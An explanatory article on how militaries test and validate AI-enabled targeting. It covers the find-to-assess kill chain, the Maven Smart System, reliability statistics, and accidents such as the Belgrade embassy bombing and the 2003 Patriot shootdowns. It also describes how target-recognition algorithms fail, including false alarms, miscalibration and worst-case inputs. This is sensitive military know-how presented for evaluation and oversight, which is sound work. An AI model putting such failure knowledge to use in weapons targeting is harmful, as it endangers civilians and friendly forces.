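# Validating the sensor-to-strike chain in AI-enabled weapons

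## The sensor-to-strike chain and the vocabulary of testing

The sensor-to-strike chain, which militaries usually call the kill chain, is the sequence of steps by which an armed force detects a possible target, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, attacks it and checks the result. It involves satellites, drones, radio links, databases, software, staff officers, commanders and weapons, and over the past decade militaries have come to use artificial intelligence for part of the work at nearly every step. A fault at any step can send a weapon to the wrong place, and people further down the chain often can't tell a faulty output from a correct one. A commander who orders a strike therefore relies on a great deal that nobody could check personally in the time available. Anyone who tests such a chain has to work out what evidence would justify the commander's reliance on the whole of it.

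The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for choosing and attacking targets, gives the official account of the steps. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reported that the Pentagon had revised the manual in September 2024 and April 2026, but that the 2018 edition was still the latest available to the public.

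### One launcher, six steps

A truck carrying a ballistic missile might spend most of its time in a tunnel and come out for only forty minutes to fire. Planners could not include it in the day's attack plan, so a strike on it would fall under dynamic targeting, the fast procedure for targets that turn up outside the plan.

Finding the truck starts before it moves, when commanders set priorities and intelligence staff work out which stretches of road a launcher is likely to use. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says commanders should not send out sensors without some idea of what they may collect. In this case, a radar satellite passes over the tunnel mouth and sends down an image. A computer-vision algorithm, trained on many labelled pictures to recognise launchers, marks one long vehicle. An analyst agrees that it deserves a closer look. This step produces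 only a nomination, which is a potential target that somebody should now investigate.

To fix the target, staff in the air operations center, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, divert a drone to film the truck. A second aircraft picks up a radio of a type that missile units use. Fusion software lines up the image, the video and the radio bearing, and displays one object at one set of coordinates. The joint manual requires three outputs from this step: a location precise enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable, and positive identification, which is based on observable characteristics such as the target's appearance, electronic emissions or response to friend-or-foe equipment. Fusion makes this easier but can also mislead the analyst. If the radio belongs to a command car 300 metres away, the software has merged two objects into one, and the identification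 looks firmer than the evidence supports.

The drone then has to track the truck until someone has assessed the effect of the strike. A tracking algorithm keeps a box around the truck from one video frame to the next. Meanwhile, staff decide which sensor takes over if the drone has to leave, and they keep updating the estimate of time remaining. Suppose the truck drives under a motorway bridge. If staff lose track of it there, they will probably have to repeat the fix under the joint manual, and possibly the find as well. But if the algorithm reattaches its box to a fuel tanker coming out the other side, staff cannot tell from the box that they have lost the truck.

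The fourth step is also called "target". It can be the longest because the staff must decide whether and how to strike. They check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire) and the no-strike list of protected places. They choose a weapon and fuse, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and clear other aircraft out of the way. Software can rank the launcher against competing targets, recommend a weapon and produce the damage estimate. An authorised commander then approves the strike, and the staff put the target data into a format that the weapon can use. Much of this depends on databases, which can go out of date. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by three analysts at the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to what appears to have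 been faulty historical data.

Engagement begins when the air operations center sends the order and coordinates over a data link such as Link 16 to a fighter crew, who must receive and understand the message. The crew and their controllers confirm that the truck is still hostile and keep watching for any reason to call off the attack. Then the crew releases a missile. In the last seconds of flight, the missile's seeker compares its camera image with a stored picture of a launcher and corrects the course, so the missile itself may also use AI.

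The drone is still circling, and an analyst uses its video to confirm whether the missile hit and to make an initial estimate of the damage, perhaps with software that compares images from before and after the strike. This is the first phase of battle damage assessment. Under the joint manual, staff generally do not recommend a second strike based on this early information, though a confirmed miss can be an exception.

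In real strikes, staff run these steps in parallel or go back to earlier ones, and a single armed drone can sometimes carry out the first five steps and some of the sixth. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that with less time to plan, staff may give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, or divert an aircraft whose munitions do not suit the target.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main real example of software that joins these steps. Palantir, an American software company, built it for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. The version she describes draws on data from diverse sensors, uses computer vision to help soldiers identify and choose targets, sends strike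 requests up the chain of command for approval, and stores the damage assessments afterwards. In Palantir's public demonstrations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes a weapon for each target. The platform's tools, many of them AI-enabled, also cover collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments, according to RUSI. The degree of automation differs from task to task.

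The attraction is speed. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than two thousand. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions evenly, each person would have a little over a minute per decision.

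Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That average of about 340 targets a day measures the pace of the strikes, but doesn't show how many targets were correctly identified.

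The Pentagon is also becoming more dependent on Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. He also moved oversight of it to the Pentagon's AI office, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story. Testers now have fewer connections between old systems to check, but a single fault in the platform can now reach several steps of the chain.

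### Recommending a target and selecting one

Maven is a decision-support system. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes such systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. The legal scholar Wolf writes in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* that the final decision, by definition, stays with a human operator. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

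The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The US Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself and arguably meets the definition. Maven does not meet it, although it uses far more AI.

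In the launcher story a person picked out the truck, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous however advanced its seeker is. If a drone were instead sent to search the valley and attack any launcher its software detected, it would be an autonomous weapon. Often the difference is a setting or a rule. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises, but Just Security reports that in the field the operator must approve each attack. The hardware is the same either way, but a commander needs different evidence when approval is required, because somebody then has to test the operator as well as the drone.

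The label "decision support" does not guarantee much deliberation either. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of a strike that the monitoring group wrote with the AI Now Institute, an analyst has three minutes to review a suspect's computer-generated risk score and confirms the score after looking at only some of the evidence. Airwars is a critic of these systems and chose the details accordingly, but the definition of decision support does not rule out such a review. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that these systems have received little attention compared with autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, recommends that states consider whether decision-support systems need a separate international process.

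The gap matters for testing because the best-known American rule is about weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to minimise failures that lead to unintended engagements, and it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have shown suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions. What it requires of the algorithm that flagged the truck is much less clear. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to NDTV, the unpublished April revision of the targeting manual describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

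### What testers mean by their words

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the recognition algorithm to find 90% of launchers in radar images of a given sharpness. Testers run it on 100 launcher images that the developers never used in training. The testers know the ground truth for these images, meaning what was really there. The algorithm finds 93, which is above the requirement, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be below 90%.

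Validation asks whether the system does what its users need in the conditions of real use. The same algorithm may mark so many fuel tankers as launchers that analysts stop looking at its alerts. It would then meet its specification and still be useless to them. Weather can have a similar effect: soldiers told Probasco that they had seen an algorithm's performance slip as conditions changed, after which the developers adjusted it. (Targeting staff also speak of "target validation", which is a separate matter. They mean the check that a target fits the commander's guidance and the law.)

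Testers gather most of this evidence during developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build the system, and it aims to find faults and confirm technical performance. For the launcher strike, engineers might feed recorded sensor data through the fusion software, or fly the missile's seeker over a test range aboard an aircraft. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions. An ordinary air operations crew, perhaps at the end of a long shift and with its radios jammed, would have to find a mock launcher among civilian lorries and hit it before it left.

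The Air Force traditionally ran developmental and operational testing as separate phases. A system that passed the first went on to the second, and one that failed the second went back. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, concluded that this arrangement fails for AI. A model in service is certain to encounter conditions absent from its training data. Its developers then have to retrain it, and testers have to check the new version under both the old and new conditions, so testing has no natural end.

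A commander should want justified confidence, which is trust in proportion to the evidence. Forty correct detections of trucks in a desert are a good reason to trust the algorithm on trucks in deserts, but a poor reason to trust it on launchers in a snowy forest. Justified confidence can be low and still useful, because a commander who knows that the algorithm misses half the launchers in heavy rain can send a drone to look.

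### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out this reasoning so that others can challenge it. It consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects the two. Engineers took the idea from safety cases, the written arguments that operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants use to justify running them. The top claim must state the conditions under which it holds. In the launcher example, it might be that the chain, when used in this region and season against this type of launcher, will hit the launcher and spare everything else at rates the commander has accepted in advance. Narrower claims sit below it, each with its own evidence and the circumstances that would defeat it.

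| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm tells launchers from other long vehicles | Scores on images with known ground truth from the same region | The enemy starts to cover its launchers with new netting |
| The fused position is accurate enough for the missile | Trials with vehicles at surveyed positions | One sensor's clock runs late |
| The track stays on one vehicle | Drone trials with bridges and traffic | Traffic is much denser than in the trials |
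| Staff reject wrong recommendations in time | Exercises in which testers plant errors | Crews in wartime handle many more targets an hour |
| The missile hits what the order specified | Live firings | Jamming degrades its navigation |
| Analysts can tell a hit from a miss | Comparison of their estimates with inspection on the ground | Smoke or cloud hides the site |

The argument that the top claim follows from the six narrower claims is the easiest part to leave out. It holds only if the conditions of each test match the outputs of the step before. If the tracking trial began from surveyed coordinates, its result holds only for tracks that begin that way, but in a real strike the track begins from whatever position the fusion software produced.

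## Why tests of separate parts do not add up to a tested chain

A strike on the launcher succeeds only if all six steps succeed, so its probability of success is a product:

P(success) = P(find) × P(fix, given find) × P(track, given find and fix) × … × P(assess, given the five earlier steps)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a step works when it starts from what the earlier steps actually delivered. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same product for attacks that proceed in phases, and notes that in this form it is the chain rule of probability. The rule holds whether or not the steps influence one another.

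If every factor is 0.95, the product is about 0.74, so roughly one attempt in four fails somewhere. At 0.99 it is about 0.94. For the whole chain to reach 0.99, each step could fail only about once in 600 attempts. (These figures count a correct assessment as part of success. Someone who only cares whether the missile hit can drop the last factor, which raises 0.74 to 0.77.)

A component test can easily measure something other than the factor in the formula. Suppose every test is reported accurately, and the tracking software scores 0.95 in a trial that starts from surveyed coordinates but 0.80 when it starts from fused positions. If the other five steps each score 0.95, the chain succeeds 62% of the time, not the 74% calculated from the trial score.

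Weather and other shared conditions cause a different error. Suppose all six steps work perfectly on clear days, each works 90% of the time on hazy days, and half of all days are hazy. Each step averages 95%, and multiplying the averages gives 74% again. The chain's true average is slightly higher, 77%, because the failures cluster on the hazy days. But on a hazy day the chain works only 53% of the time, which a commander could not tell from either average.

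The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees operational testing independently of the programs tested. Hobson, Werner and colleagues, who work there, write in *Proven Warfighting Capabilities Delivered at the Speed of Need* that joint operations "bring into question the entire concept of testing one system at a time". They want to test mission threads, in which all the systems that a mission uses work together. They add that the systems in a thread receive updates at different times, so a result for the thread can go out of date when any one of them changes.

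### Redundancy and common-cause failure

The usual remedy for an unreliable step is to do it twice. If two independent sensors each find the launcher with probability 0.9, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so at least one finds it with probability 0.99. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for software made up of many AI agents, gives this formula but warns that it holds only if the failures are sufficiently independent. Two providers that use the same model and data source may fail together.

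Suppose staff aim both sensors using the same stored record of the tunnel's location. If the record is wrong, both sensors point at the wrong valley and the second adds nothing. If such records are wrong 5% of the time, two sensors find the launcher with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, and adding more sensors that rely on the same record cannot raise that above 0.95. The faulty record is a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes several steps or checks fail at once.

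Missile defence analysts have worked with this limit for decades. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, writes the probability of destroying a warhead as

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

where k is the chance that one interceptor hits a warhead that the defence has tracked, and n is the number of interceptors, whose failures the formula treats as independent. P(track) takes in everything that affects all the shots together, such as failing to detect the warhead, mistaking it for a decoy, or failing to send its track to the interceptors. With P(track) at 0.95 and k at 0.8, one interceptor gives 0.76, two give 0.91 and four give almost 0.95. The fifth is practically useless.

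The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) notes that the same component might fail in every interceptor, and that debris or thruster signals from one interceptor can confuse the sensors of the next. Ordinary tests may not reveal a component fault that all the interceptors share. According to the group's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, a test of an American long-range interceptor reportedly failed because of a battery problem. The problem apparently affected every interceptor of both types then in use, but had shown up only under more demanding test conditions.

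A military might use a second AI model to check the first, but studies of language models suggest that the two may make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as capability rose. Software that recognises launchers in radar images may behave differently, but anyone who adds a second recogniser trained on the same images should measure how much its errors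 overlap with the first one's before counting it as a check.

### Failed strikes and wrong strikes

In a failed strike, the weapon does not have its intended effect on the target, perhaps because the launcher drives away or the missile lands in a field. In a wrong strike, the force attacks something it would not have chosen to attack had it known what it was. Both count as a lack of success in the product formula, but a more reliable weapon reduces failed strikes and can make wrong ones more likely. Suppose staff have misidentified a fuel tanker as the launcher and approved the strike. The tanker has a 64% chance of being hit if tracking and engagement each work 80% of the time, and a 98% chance if each works 99% of the time.

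The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, was a wrong strike of this kind. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), an intelligence officer had its street address but no coordinates, and estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that is too imprecise for aiming bombs. The building the officer picked, some 300 metres from the right one, was the Chinese embassy. Staff then searched their databases for protected sites nearby and found none, because every database that listed the embassy still had it at its old address about four miles away.

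Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told Congress that the bomber crew "did exactly what it was told to do". No test of the aircraft, the bombs or the crew would have exposed the error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial accidents to AI, argues that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended, and that good scores for a component do not establish safety. Belgrade fits this argument imperfectly, since the databases were plainly out of date. But they were databases of targets, and the people who maintained them paid little attention to embassies, which were not targets.

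Reviewers at two headquarters also missed the mistake. The CIA called their database review "a circular process" because they compared the target's coordinates with information that an analyst had already entered from the same target package. One intelligence officer, who was not part of the formal review, remembered seeing separate information some years earlier that put the target headquarters a block away. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack, but by the time he raised the matter again, the aircraft was on its way.

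A review is less likely to catch a misidentification if it relies on the same data that caused it. Suppose a force nominates 1,000 targets and has misidentified 10 of them. An independent review that catches 90% of misidentifications leaves one. If a faulty database caused all 10 errors, a review that relies on the same database approves all 10. If the database caused only six, the review would catch most of the other four and leave between six and seven errors in total. Testers who planted only other kinds of errors in an exercise could accurately report that reviewers caught 90% of them, but that rate would not apply to errors caused by the database.

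Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia*, also sorted the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage by cause. In 10, the weapon damaged its intended target but also killed civilians, as when a passenger train reached a railway bridge at the same moment as the bomb. Mechanical faults caused two cases, human error in identifying the target caused three, and 14 were unexplained at the time. The remaining case was the embassy, which Hamre described as the only misidentification during target development among 900 targets struck. He put the system's success rate at 99.9%. Showing such a rate in advance would take many trials.

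### How many trials would be enough

Suppose a system works with probability R on each trial. The chance that it works n times in a row is R^n. Testers want n to be large enough that a system no better than R would rarely get through without a failure. If they want confidence C, they accept a chance of 1 − C that it does. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

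To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, which is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.1, rounded up. They need 2,995 for 99.9% and about 30,000 for 99.99%. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

These are minimum figures. A system that is exactly 99% reliable would pass the 299-trial test only one time in twenty, and even a 99.9% reliable system would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. After one failure, testers need 473 trials in total to support the original claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, once the fault is fixed, keeping the failure on the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero, which testers may be tempted to do.

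A test of 299 complete strikes would include fewer strikes than an average day of Operation Epic Fury. If 99% of the targets were correct, there would still be three or four wrong strikes a day at that pace. If 99.9% were correct, about 13 of the campaign's 13,000 targets would be wrong. To support that 99.9% figure, testers would need roughly 3,000 complete live strikes, with real sensors, crews and missiles, and no mistakes. Live trials can expose common errors, but a test range couldn't plausibly run enough of them to rule out rare ones.

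Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the formula to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Separate tests could solve part of the problem, but only if each step received realistic inputs, including errors, and testers can't know what those inputs are until they have run the steps together. With such inputs, if each of the six steps passed 299 trials without a failure, the results together would support 99% reliability for the whole chain, just as 299 successful complete strikes would. A chain with a 1% failure rate would pass all those trials only one time in twenty, however the 1% was divided among the steps.

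The formula also assumes that the probability of failure is the same in every trial and that failures are independent, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) spells out. Three hundred passes over the same truck on the same afternoon are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) bases its calculation on randomly chosen test cases. For the result to apply to a war, testers would have to draw those cases from the conditions of that war. This is much harder for weapons than for cars, because an enemy will look for the conditions in which the system performs worst. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, tie any claim of reliability to a stated period and stated operating conditions, and argue that average benchmark accuracy is no substitute for such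 a claim.

Testers must also recognise a failure when they see one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to limit the chance of encountering a type of failure not yet seen in testing, but the method still requires a way to judge whether each output is a failure. Testers who scored the Belgrade target against the databases of 1999 would have recorded a success.

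### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, did its main job well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. During the same campaign, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

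Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot fire units, with two shootdowns, or about one per 20,000 sorties. To show a rate that low by the formula, testers would need some 61,000 sorties without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war. Friendly sorties also outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about half the missiles crews saw on their screens would have been false.

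The Defense Science Board blamed weaknesses in identification, communications and the way crews operated the system. All three appear in the loss of the Tornado on 22 March, which the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes in detail.

Identification depended on a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Tornado's IFF passed its check on the ground, but British investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and learned that the cockpit might not display some such failures, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft with a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted version of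 IFF had performed very poorly in general. Training exercises had already shown this many times, and the panel could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay to a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was returning. The British investigators thought the poor connection might also partly explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. If so, the missing equipment weakened two safeguards. The second mode might still not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have disabled both IFF modes.

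The battery's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and one criterion was the lack of an IFF reply. The crew queried the aircraft and heard nothing, but this was not independent evidence, because the same dead transponder had helped to produce the classification. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had followed their rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence.

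In the F/A-18 case, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement is much weaker confirmation if all three relied on the same tracks or the same classification. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

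Better component testing would have helped in 2003. The Tornado's transponder was broken, and the military already knew that encrypted IFF worked badly. But several other causes lay in how the parts fitted together. Planners had set the Tornado's route home without accounting for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the reach of their missiles. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the coalition used it while many of its own aircraft were flying in the area.

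The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but that helps only if they have reliable information. In December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, believing they were incoming missiles. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose crew ejected, and another narrowly missed the second. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that both IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and a helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. Navy investigators held the captain responsible for a decision they considered wrong given the information he had. They also found that the cruiser had spent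 only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and the Navy later found an IFF software problem on ships across the fleet.

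## Testing the algorithms that recognise targets

A recognition algorithm is one of the easier parts of the chain to test, because testers can run it on 300,000 stored images at little cost, whereas firing 300 missiles would be extremely expensive. The hard parts are choosing the images, knowing what they show, and counting errors in a way that helps the people who will act on the output.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

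Imagine that a radar satellite captures 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The algorithm marks 90 of the launchers and misses 10. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which adds 495 false alarms. Testers set out such results in a confusion matrix:

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as launchers | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not marked | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
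| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real launchers that the algorithm marks, here 90%. Precision is the share of marked vehicles that are launchers, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. About 85% of the alerts an analyst checks will therefore be false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, hides this. It is 95% in the example, but an algorithm that never marked anything would score 99%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the extreme case of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

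Precision is low in the example because launchers are rare. If p is the share of vehicles that are launchers, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

If the test set had equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, testers would measure a precision of 95% for the same algorithm. That figure would badly overstate its precision on the 10,000 vehicles. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9% to reach even 50% precision there without losing recall.

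Developers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Most recognition algorithms give each vehicle a score and mark it as a target if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed launchers. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose developers earn incentives for a high probability of detection. Training would then penalise missed attacks so heavily that false alarms might make the detector unusable.

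The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm wastes some flying time if an analyst only sends a drone for a second look, but it can lead to a strike on the wrong target if an autonomous weapon attacks whatever its software marks. The guidebook therefore advises against relying on a standard summary such as the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally.

Many algorithms also report a confidence level with each answer. An algorithm is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the vehicles it labels as launchers with 90% confidence should be launchers. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

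Calibration, like precision, depends on how common launchers are. Suppose a confidence score of 90% is exactly right on a test set where half the vehicles are launchers. That score must then be nine times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. Where other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, there will be 9 launchers for every 99 other vehicles with that score, so only about 8% of the vehicles with that score will be launchers. Staff who know roughly how rare launchers are can correct for this, but only if they also know the mix of vehicles in the test set.

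### Manual 5000.101 and the data that developers must not see

The Pentagon's main rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the operational test office issued in December 2024. It distinguishes four sets of data:

- Developers use training data to build the model. Nobody may use these data to judge its operational performance.
- Validation data come from the same population. Developers use them to check how well the model is learning and to adjust its settings. (This is a narrower use of "validation" than the one in the rest of this subject.)
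- Developers and testers share the test data, so that both evaluate the finished model in the same way.
- Independent test data have no item in common with the other three sets, and testers do not share them with the developers.

Developers can spoil a test set without being dishonest. Suppose they train 20 versions of the launcher algorithm, each with a true recall of 90%, and test them on the same 100 launcher images. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will typically score about 95% by luck. The developers will choose that version and report its score, but its recall on new images will be about 90%. If they also study the images it missed and adjust the model to catch them, the score will rise further, perhaps without the model improving on any other images.

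Besides keeping the independent set secret, testers must meet the manual's other requirements for it. The set must represent real operations, use existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data. Testers must also have access to the developers' training data so that they can check for overlap. The ban on items common to both sets still allows near-duplicates, such as two frames taken a second apart from one drone video. The manual suggests that testers measure how similar the test and training sets are, which should expose these near-duplicates.

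Launchers are rare, so real pictures of them may be scarce, and the manual allows artificial ones. An algorithm trained on artificial images will work on real ones only if both contain the patterns it relies on. According to the guidebook, developers typically don't know in advance which patterns those will be.

Under the manual, testers may examine the model by itself, including how well it resists deliberate deception. They must then test it inside the complete system, with its other components and users. Testing the complete system can reveal faults that no test of the original model would show. For example, engineers may compress a recognition model to fit a drone's small processor, and the compressed version can give different answers. The manual also requires testers to evaluate the consequences of errors, but it leaves minimum recall and precision to each program's requirements.

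The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Both are harder to score than a recogniser. An image of a truck has one correct label, but in reinforcement learning testers may only be able to judge a choice once the task is over. People also use generative models for many tasks they were not specifically trained for, so testers must find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does any one of them.

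The manual's procedures cover the algorithm that detects a truck but not the language model that summarises a thousand such detections, an exclusion that now matters a good deal for Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that the platform's language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and can search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

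The operational test office promised to update the manual when methods for these kinds of AI matured, but apparently hasn't done so yet. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as recent as July 2026 and still shows the December 2024 edition with no changes. The February 2025 guidebook was also due to cover more of this topic in later editions, but the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and lists none.

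### Choosing the conditions

Launchers can stand in different terrain, weather and light, at different angles to the sensor, and under different kinds of concealment. Four settings for each of these five conditions give 1,024 combinations, and testers can rarely stage them all. Combinatorial testing uses a smaller set, and here 16 well-chosen combinations are enough to pair every setting of each condition with every setting of every other. This works well if failures come from one condition or a pair of them, such as snow at dusk. But the 16 tests include only a quarter of the possible three-way combinations, so they could easily miss a failure that needs snow, dusk and netting together.

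Testers can apply the same counting to data they already have. If the training images include snow and netting but never both in one picture, that combination is a sensible one to test for failures. The guidebook mentions such measures but describes them as a subject of current research. It also notes that a test set can be too different from the training data as well as too similar. If it is too different, the model may fail without the testers learning much about why.

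Testers usually estimate performance between the points they have tried. If an aircraft flies well at 3,000 and 5,000 metres, it will probably fly well at 4,000. Recognition algorithms are often less predictable, and a change too small for a person to notice can make one mistake a launcher for a bus. The guidebook therefore recommends separate tests for average and worst-case performance. Testers can search for the worst cases by using the result of each test to choose the next. If a slight blur lowers the launcher's score, for example, they add a little glare. Such a search can show that a serious failure exists, but it can't show how common failures are, because the testers deliberately looked for conditions that cause them.

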